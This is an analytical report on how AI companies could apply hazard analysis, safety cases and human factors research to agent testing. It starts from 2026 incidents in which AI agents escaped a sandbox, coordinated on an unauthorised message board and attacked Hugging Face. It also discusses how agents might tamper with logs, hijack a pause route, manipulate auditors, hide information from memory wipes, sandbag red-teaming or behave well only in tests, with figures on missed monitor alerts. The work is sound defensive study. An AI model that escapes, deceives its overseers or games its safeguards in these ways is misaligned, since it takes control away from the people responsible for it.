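In early April, before the July incidents, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also switched to safeguards and security, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic described this effort in a post that opens with the July incidents, so readers could easily mistake it for a response to them.

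Also in April, while overhauling its security, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use, though reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings. According to Anthropic, the security hardening missed evaluations, especially outside evaluations.

This counts against the simplest version of the separation argument, in which alignment researchers get into trouble because they lack security engineers. Anthropic had plenty of security engineers, and they had unusual authority. The gap was at the boundary between the company and a contractor. Anthropic still says that its "internal security posture" did not contribute to the July incidents, because they took place in someone else's environment. That is true of its own network, but the models were Anthropic's, and the company decided to run them in that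 environment without their usual safeguards.

One could still argue that the separation between disciplines obscured the boundary with the contractor. A security team may see an outside test environment as a research matter, while researchers may assume that the contractor has handled security. Anthropic has published nothing that confirms or rules this out.

### Other explanations

Neither company names a separation between disciplines as a cause. The idea that it was one is an inference, mainly from the warnings that did not reach OpenAI's leaders, the monitors that did not cover its research runs, and the gap in Anthropic's April effort. Several other explanations fit some of the same facts.

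OpenAI emphasises that the agents exploited unknown software flaws, which no security engineer could have patched in advance. But defence in depth is meant to cope with such flaws. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a hundred attempts. If they are independent, they fail together once in 10,000. If one failure in ten takes out both, because both depend on the same server, they fail together about once in 1,000. OpenAI's arrangement had this kind of dependence. Its network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the package server could fetch things on the agent's behalf. Unknown flaws also don't explain the first message board, which required none, or Anthropic's incidents, in which the connection was open.

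Another explanation is that the models improved faster than anyone expected. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents going on the offensive without authorisation, and writes that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It has also called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This is a good explanation of why the sandbox failed, but a poor one of why the work continued in late June, a month after staff had watched agents get round the controls. Anthropic's security team had also seen enough by early April to reorganise much of the company.

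The timeline is at least as consistent with haste as with the separation of the fields. OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests the next day. California sued the company on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and did not follow its own policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

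IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that no court has ruled on these allegations, and that the 80 cases are ones OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint says OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led it to contact Hugging Face.

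If the Attorney General is right, adding specialists from other fields would have achieved little, because a company in that much of a hurry would have overruled them or not asked them. Haste can also deepen the separation between fields. Frequent launches do this between incidents, and during an incident, an on-call engineer who already has a plausible explanation for an alert may not consult another team.

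Unknown flaws and growing capability best explain how OpenAI's agents got out. They do little to explain why staff let the tests continue, which seems to require some failure of judgement or communication. A divide between disciplines could have caused such a failure, but so could an overworked on-call team or a manager who wanted the results that week. Showing that the divide caused harm would require evidence that the people who saw the message board in May worked on alignment, that they had no good way to reach the security responders, and that the responders would have stopped the June run if alerted. None of this is public. It is plausible that the separation contributed, and the incidents make it more so, but they do not prove it.

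The lawsuit may produce more evidence if it brings out internal records. The Attorney General complains that OpenAI has so far answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers and check whether existing safeguards would catch them. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. As ITPro describes them, none of these assignments covers how warnings pass between teams. METR's separate investigation at Anthropic could come closer to covering this, because Anthropic has agreed to let its employees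 share confidential information with the investigators for at least eight weeks.

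## Hazard analysis and safety cases

Systems safety engineers could offer AI companies two tools in particular, hazard analysis and safety cases. Both start from the principle, stated in Leveson's *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, that safety is a property of a system, not of its components.

### A property of the whole

Engineers traditionally estimated how safe a machine was from the reliability of its parts. If a system needs all $n$ of its parts and they fail independently, the chance that nothing breaks is

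$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n ,$$

where $r_i$ is the chance that part $i$ works. But accidents can happen even if every $r_i$ equals 1. Leveson and Thomas describe a naval pilot who followed a test plan by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. The aircraft's software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile. In Washington State, car ferries came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car moving with its engine off. On a ferry, that meant all of them.

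The calculation also assumes that parts behave the same alone as they do together, and that no feedback loops connect them. Developers make the same assumptions when they test a model by itself and then build it into a larger system. The assumptions fail if agents can leave notes for one another or if the model can tell that it is in a test.

A safe system can also contain unreliable parts. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of weather prediction in aviation. A wrong forecast rarely endangers a flight, because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

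The parts still matter. For example, a model's tendency to look for a way out of its sandbox is a property of the model, and reducing it makes almost any system that contains the model safer. Leveson's examples support the narrower conclusion that engineers can know a great deal about each part and still not know whether the system is safe.

### STPA on a test environment

Suppose a company spends several weeks testing an agent on programming tasks in a sandbox. An automated monitor reads the log of the agent's actions, an on-call engineer can stop the run, and a manager decides which tests go ahead. An analyst would apply STPA to this arrangement in four steps.

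She begins with the losses that the company and others would find unacceptable. Damage to somebody else's computers is one, and a leak of the company's secrets is another. A third, which is easier to forget, is a test result that misleads the company about its own model. She then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses:

- the agent runs commands on a machine outside the test
- the agent can read passwords that its task does not require
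- the log differs from what the agent did.

Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint the system must enforce, such as "the agent must not run commands on a machine outside the test".

In the second step she draws the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands to whom, and what feedback each controller receives.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
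| Manager | The test schedule | Approves a run, sets its deadline, approves a restart | The engineer's weekly summary |
| Engineer | The run | Pauses, resumes or ends it | Alerts and the log |
| Monitor | One agent's session | Pauses it for ten minutes and alerts the engineer | The log |
| Sandbox | The agent's connections | Allows or blocks each one | Connection requests |
| Model | Tools inside the sandbox | Runs a command | The command's output |

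A controller acts on its process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls, which it forms partly from feedback (Thomas, 2024). A controller with a false process model can give a dangerous command while working exactly as designed. The table shows where false beliefs might come from. The manager hears about the run once a week, and both the monitor and the engineer depend on a log that the agent might be able to alter.

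The third step is to find unsafe control actions. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways. The table above has ten control actions, so she has forty questions, many of which she can answer quickly. For "the engineer pauses the run", she might write the following.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| She does not take it | The run continues while the agent is using an outside machine |
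| She takes it | The pause also shuts off the monitor, while a program that the agent started elsewhere keeps running |
| She takes it at the wrong time | She pauses the run after the agent has copied the passwords |
| It lasts for the wrong time | She resumes the run after closing one hole, and the agent looks for another |

Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. A competent engineer might let the run continue because the alert says only "network scan detected", and scanning may be part of the task. She might see the danger but believe that only the manager can stop an expensive run, and the manager is asleep. She might hesitate because the manager has told her that the results are due on Friday. Or she might press the pause button without effect, because the command passes through a server that the agent has taken over.

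These scenarios lead to requirements. An alert has to name the machine the agent contacted and whether it belongs to the test. The engineer needs written authority to stop any run without asking permission. The pause command should travel by a route the agent cannot reach, and the run should stop by itself if nobody answers an alert. Somebody other than the person waiting for the results should approve a restart.

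A test of the model alone would find none of this. It might show that the model tries to leave its sandbox in 2% of runs, which is valuable and which STPA cannot estimate. But the figure would be 2% whether or not the engineer had the authority to act. Over 500 runs, the company should expect about ten attempts. If the sandbox stops nine of them, the harm from the tenth depends largely on how long the agent stays out:

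$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} .$$

OpenAI limits some of these times by allowing 30 minutes to raise an alert and 30 more to rule out a false positive. An STPA analyst would ask what an agent can do in that hour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and a faster response may add more.

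*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a safeguard for long sessions inside the company. When a monitor pauses a session, the user examines the alert and can let the model continue if it looks like a false alarm. In STPA terms, the user is a controller, but one who wants the job finished and so has a reason to dismiss the alert.

### Published analyses of frontier AI

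*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, written by Simon Mylius in 2025, applies all four steps to an AI research agent. Its example predates July 2026, so it did not have the benefit of hindsight. The agent works inside an AI company, runs experiments on confidential code and can open web pages. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The analysis focuses on one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property, and one of 18 hazards, in which the agent sends confidential data outside the company.

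Mylius traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. In one scenario, an agent persuades a human auditor that a harmful piece of code is fine, and he lets it through. The causes are partly technical, because the agent has a channel through which to persuade him, and partly human. In another, a command to wipe the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing checks that the wipe worked. In the most organisational scenario, security staff detect an attempted theft but keep the agent running under closer watch, because they lack the authority to overrule research leaders who want the work done.

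Parts of the analysis look prescient. It lists unauthorised communication channels as a hazard, and in one scenario the agent hides information in files it is allowed to edit, so that the information survives a memory wipe. A year later, OpenAI's agents were using an unauthorised message board, and staff let their run continue. Why staff did so is still unknown, so the resemblance to the scenario about authority may be superficial. Any long enough list of scenarios will also match some later event. Mylius took his set-up from researchers in AI control, who had already outlined a safety case for such an agent and treated the agent as suspect from the start. The analysis therefore supports combining the two fields more than it supports either one alone.

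Mylius demonstrated the method on a published description of a system, not on a company's actual network and staff. He compared his results informally with the existing outline, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and did not have a second team analyse the same system by another method. He grants that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, but he doubts the companies' current practice. Their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic way to look for hazards, so it is hard to tell what they have missed.

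Other applications have less to do with frontier models. *E-LENS* (2025), for example, uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements and counts a loss of fairness among the losses to prevent. Mylius also mentions earlier case studies on narrow AI systems.

Better comparisons exist outside AI. Leveson and Thomas report that in every evaluation against older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson writes that when an independent team used STPA to look for ways that a US missile defence system might launch by accident, the team found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of them, every component was working as intended. These results are impressive, but Leveson developed the method, and the number of scenarios it finds is a poor measure of its value unless someone also counts how many mattered.

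A pilot at Google gives a rough idea of the effort required. Two engineers spent five months part-time analysing the reliability of a service. Mylius reports that fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He proposes that an AI company start similarly small, with one or two people and one threat, and record the hours spent and the new hazards found. Such a pilot would provide the comparison that the published work lacks, particularly if a second team used the company's usual workshops on the same system.

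### The International AI Safety Report

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts, appeared in January 2025. Dobbe published his criticism about a week later, objecting to the report's definitions. Its glossary describes a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, but does not include the users. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Someone who starts from these definitions will look for remedies in the model and its filters, and may overlook staff training, working procedures or a ban on using AI for a particular job.

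He also thinks the report confuses safety with reliability. Its statement that no method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs is about the reliability of a component. A more reliable system can do more harm, as when more accurate facial recognition helps someone persecute a minority. He also objects to calling the results of malfunctions "unintended harms". He argues that developers are responsible for preventing the harm once they can foresee that people will rely on faulty output, whatever the users intended.

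The 2025 report does discuss systems safety, which it describes as applying engineering and management principles to hazards throughout a system's life. It says that for general-purpose AI this includes the interactions between hardware, software, organisational structures and human factors. Dobbe welcomes the passage, which comes at the start of the part on managing risk, but points out that the executive summary omits it. The 2026 edition recommends layering several safeguards because each can fail. This approach, known as defence in depth, answers Dobbe's criticism only if some of the layers are organisational.

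His complaint about the definitions is fair, but it is partly about scope, since the report set out to cover mainly technical methods. His boldest conclusion is that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because he defines safety relative to a context and a general-purpose model has no single context. That doesn't help anybody choose between two models, and his advice to prefer simpler and more specialised systems where lives are at stake doesn't help a company whose business is general-purpose agents. But such a company's test environment is a particular system, with a known network and known staff, so the model's many possible uses are no reason for the company not to analyse it.

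### Building a safety case

STPA produces a list of things that could go wrong. A safety case is meant to persuade a sceptical reader that the people in charge have dealt with them. Its writers start with a claim about a specific system used in a specific way, then break it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. For the invented test environment, one branch might look like this.

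1. The agent test is acceptably safe to run on this network for the next two weeks.
2. One hazard is that the agent runs commands on an outside machine. The sandbox blocks every known route to such a machine, and if the agent finds another, the engineer will stop the run within 15 minutes.
3. The engineer can do this because alerts name the outside machine, she has written authority to stop the run, and the pause command does not pass through the test network.
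4. The evidence is a supervised attempt to break out the day before, and an unannounced drill at 3 a.m. in which the engineer stopped the run after nine minutes.

Mylius suggests building the whole safety case from an STPA, so that each loss, hazard, unsafe control action and scenario has its own claim. When a company replaces its monitor, reviewers can see which claims relied on the old one.

Safety cases are routine in several industries. Petrochemical plants have to submit them to a regulator (Sujan and colleagues, 2016), and European railway and international automotive standards require them (Hobbs, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, 2015). Researchers began adapting them for advanced AI in about 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies use them in decisions about both developing and releasing a model. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can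 safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, present them as a way for a company to carry out the promises in its safety framework.

The UK institute AISI noted in 2024 that it was still easy to argue that existing models would not cause the most severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because tests showing that they lacked the necessary abilities were enough. AISI expected more capable models to need other arguments. Since the summer of 2026, no company has been able to argue that its best agents can't get out of a sandbox. It has to show that its safeguards will hold, that the model will not try, or both.

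### OpenAI's proposal

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure this would be enough but thought full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today". By 18 November, OpenAI was reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

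The main change is the timing of safety checks. Companies had concentrated these checks on the period before release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face included a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before outsiders can use it. In the research stage, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies most on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to attack the sandboxes.

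OpenAI already has evidence it could use in a safety case. It found that its new monitoring would have caught the July attack early, but a September incident is better evidence because the monitoring's designers could not have known about it in advance. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

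The same incident counts against a different claim in the safety case, because the model should not have been able to reach the internet at all. A good safety case would have to include both facts.

The bigger difference from older industries is who reviews the safety case. A petrochemical company sends its case to an outside regulator, whereas OpenAI's own staff write and review its cases. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These bodies can say no, and OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions. But they belong to the organisation that a delay would hurt.

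### The Nimrod

Safety engineers have their own reasons to be wary of safety cases. The best known is the loss of an RAF Nimrod, which caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) recounts that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which its makers had finished the year before.

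Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, and it missed the key dangers. Those who worked on it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the job became paperwork.

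Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a significant proportion of the defence ministry's other safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists them. The documents were too long, used obscure language and failed to concentrate on the major hazards. The ministry routinely paid outside consultants to write them, some of whom might never have seen the aircraft.

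An AI company could easily repeat several of these mistakes. After running the same kind of test two hundred times without trouble, it might simply assume the next one is safe. It could leave the writing of the safety case to a compliance team that has never watched a test, or to a language model, which can produce three hundred fluent pages overnight. Using a language model creates a new problem, because length used to be at least a weak sign of effort.

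People disagree about what the Nimrod accident shows about safety cases. In her slides, Leveson writes that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* gives a less sweeping account, in which Haddon-Cave describes the safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the accident and blames the people who wasted it. Haddon-Cave (2017) still saw value in safety cases, and in a lecture to the nuclear industry he compared building one to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude.

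### Confirmation bias

Leveson's main criticism would apply even to diligent authors. She writes that there is always a way to argue that something is safe, whether or not it is. People who set out to prove a system safe will notice the evidence that helps them and explain away the rest. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument that it is safe.

A little probability theory shows what is at stake. A reviewer who reads a completed safety case should update her opinion by

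$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsafe})} .$$

Suppose that 90% of systems are safe. If safe systems pass a safety-case review 95% of the time and unsafe ones 90%, a pass raises the chance that a system is safe to only 90.5%. If hostile reviewers reject 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a pass raises it to 97.6%. So the value of a safety case depends mostly on how often unsafe systems fail the review. Rae and Alexander's *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* uses the term "probative blindness" for the first situation, in which a safety activity reassures people without justification, and says that it is visible in everyday safety work as well as after accidents.

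Other safety engineers think Leveson exaggerates. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, posted to a safety engineering mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft under a different system did not suffer badly from confirmation bias if it were such a problem. A post in a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. This suggests that the bias is not unique to safety cases, but it doesn't show that it is small.

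Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject as false the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the worry about confirmation bias credible. There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues cite studies that found such evidence lacking, and Leveson says there is almost none. However, the evidence for STPA comes largely from the people who promote it.

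Alignment researchers have raised the same worry about themselves. The forum post *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* warns that asking people to argue that a system is safe may encourage motivated reasoning. It also quotes Joshua Clymer, who has written on AI safety cases and expects most of their value to come from making researchers think more clearly. That benefit doesn't depend on anyone believing the conclusion, but it goes to the people who write the case, so a company loses it by giving the job to consultants or a chatbot.

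A partial remedy is to have somebody else write the opposite case. In the invented test, a second team would get the same evidence and argue that the run should stop. Before anyone sees the results, both teams would write down which results would count against the run, such as a drill in which the engineer took more than 15 minutes. Companies would not have to work all of this out alone, because specialists from older industries have joined the debate about AI safety cases, including Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

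### Unknown rates and strategic models

A sceptic could still doubt that these methods suit AI. Engineers who write a safety case for a railway brake know roughly how often brakes fail, but nobody knows how often a new model will misbehave. The model may also act strategically against the engineers, which a brake cannot do.

Missing failure rates are less of a problem for STPA, which does not use them. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best guide when data are sparse and the potential harm is severe. But a team cannot use STPA to determine which scenarios are most likely, so it has to rank them by severity and its own judgement. Quantifying that judgement does not necessarily help. NASA (2016) examined proposed methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety argument and found that they could give implausible results.

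The gap matters more for safety cases that rely on tests. Clymer points out that a problem may be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. By the earlier formula, 3,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in a thousand. A model that does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks would probably pass them all, but a company whose customers run a million tasks a day should expect about a hundred dangerous actions in that time. This happened on a smaller scale when OpenAI gave some employees a model built for long tasks. OpenAI reported that they saw new kinds of failure that its earlier evaluations had not captured. It withdrew access and wrote new tests before restoring it. A safety case for such a model should probably expire after a few weeks unless someone renews it using what users have found.

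Strategic behaviour is harder to deal with, but STPA can at least include it. A tutorial from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, covers deliberate losses as well as accidental ones, and Mylius's analysis includes an agent that tries to manipulate its auditor. An analyst can treat the model as a controller with its own aims and ask what it would do to each of the other controllers. But she can list only a finite number of routes to a loss, and an agent that tries thousands may find one she missed. It may also look for a single weakness that defeats two safeguards at once, so a safety case cannot multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

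The outlook for a safety case depends on what its argument relies on. Some safety cases would rely on the model's good intentions, by claiming that it is not scheming, that is, not secretly working against its developers. *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, which summarises a 2024 report written with researchers from the UK institute, METR, Redwood Research and Berkeley, outlines such an argument and states that the outline lacks details that a strong case would need. The main difficulty is that the evidence consists of the model's behaviour in tests, and a scheming model would try to behave well in tests.

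Other safety cases would rest on the claim that the model will fail to escape even if it is trying to. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the sandboxes, which produces evidence for this kind of claim. The evidence depends on how hard the attackers try, and a model that preferred a weak sandbox might hold back. Human attackers can check some of the model's work. They can also check claims that don't depend on the model's intentions, such as whether the network has a route to the internet, whether the engineer may stop the run on her own authority, and whether the run stops when she presses the button.

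## People as part of the safeguards

Many AI safeguards rely on a person for the last step. A coding agent asks its user for approval before running a command, a monitor pages an engineer, or a rater decides which of two answers a model should learn from. Human factors specialists have long studied similar jobs, mostly among radar operators, pilots and control-room staff, and have found that people often do them badly even when they try hard.

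### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described what happens to the operator of a chemical plant or an aircraft when a computer takes over most of the work. Designers automate partly because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

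Taking over from an automated system requires skills that watching it does not maintain. A practised operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner when a fault calls for more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm, as pilots of the 737 MAX had to, has no such preparation.

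She also worried that the next generation of people supervising automated plants would lack the experience of the first, who had learned by running them manually. There is some recent evidence of skill loss in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors whose clinics had introduced an AI system that highlights growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the system, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

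Companies install computers to make certain decisions faster and better than people can, then ask an operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down readings without taking them in.

### Vigilance and automation bias

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved one step round a blank dial every second, and press a key whenever it moved two steps instead. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

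Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's research, claims that nobody can watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. Her claim is a little strong, because Mackworth's volunteers still caught almost three-quarters of the pointer jumps they were watching for. But those jumps came about 24 times an hour, while an engineer watching a well-behaved AI agent might wait weeks for anything dangerous.

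Automation bias can affect people who are paying attention. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students simulated flying tasks. Half had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response. The researchers told them that the aid was good but imperfect and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the gauges contradicted it. Professional pilots made similar errors in a related experiment.

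These figures cover only cases where the aid failed. An aid that is nearly always right may still improve performance overall, so the experiment is weak evidence against automation, though stronger evidence against counting the person as an independent safeguard.

### One real alert in a hundred

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 95% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the rest. In a million actions, it will flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

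$$\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0094,$$

or fewer than 1 in 100.

An engineer who spends a minute on each alert needs about 168 hours, roughly a working month, to find the 95 dangerous actions. If she dismissed every alert unread, she would be right more than 99% of the time and might not discover a mistake for weeks. In laboratory studies by James Bliss and colleagues in the 1990s, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If she responded at that rate, she and the monitor together would stop about 1% of the dangerous actions.

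A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, because about 99% of the alerts would still be false even if it caught every dangerous action. For half of the alerts to be real, its designers would have to cut the rate of false alarms about a hundredfold.

Real monitors also face a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 1 alert in 900 would be real after the first stage and 1 in 50 after the second. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly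 be from 9% to 30%.

### Approving an agent's actions

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that they read some of what they are shown, although they may reject a plan for reasons other than danger.

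Many users set up their agents to avoid permission questions. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written standing rules that in practice let the agent run almost any code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff.

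Requests for a user's approval are often poorly designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the request did not include enough information for them to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Before asking users to be more careful, a human factors specialist would redesign the request to show which files the command will change.

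To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

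The results also suggest how little a tired reviewer adds to a classifier. The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught only six of those:

$$\frac{6}{116}\approx 5\%, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{137}{937}\approx 15\%$$

of the commands that the classifier also caught. So the two safeguards tended to fail on the same commands. Requiring both to approve would have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%.

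Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. The decline over a session may also partly reflect who was left, because people who click fastest reach 50 requests soonest. Still, the older research gives reason to expect this result.

People did much better in a smaller experiment. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote rules in advance about matters such as spending money or deleting things. The group that approved each action let through about 40% of the excessive ones, compared with about 46% for automated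 review and 60% for written rules.

The rules mostly failed because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 they wrote. Those rules left the decisions to the participants, who approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already set the limits.

In Yan's experiment, 7 actions in 18 deserved a refusal, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People are better at finding things that turn up often. Yan's participants also practised on examples first and made only a few decisions. The two experiments used different automated reviewers, so they don't show whether people or software do the job better.

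Experienced users seem to move from approving individual actions to watching the agent work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of a company study, reports that they automatically approve all actions more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but it gives them the kind of monitoring task that Mackworth's volunteers did badly. Frequent interruptions also don't show that users catch the dangerous actions.

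*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear down human reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A threat model for an agent should therefore include the people who approve its actions.

### Checking finished work

People who review an agent's finished work have more time, but faulty work may look convincing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults with usable results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

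In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but they often tested the wrong thing. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases across the tasks, participants produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it.

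Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly. They caught 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the older finding that reliable automation makes people less watchful. Participants fixed 28% of the faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. The feedback may have helped, and they may also have learned to expect hidden faults.

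Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This makes skill loss more worrying, because a programmer who delegates most of her work may get little practice at the skill she needs to check it. In an earlier set of interviews, one person said their own coding was "getting rusty".

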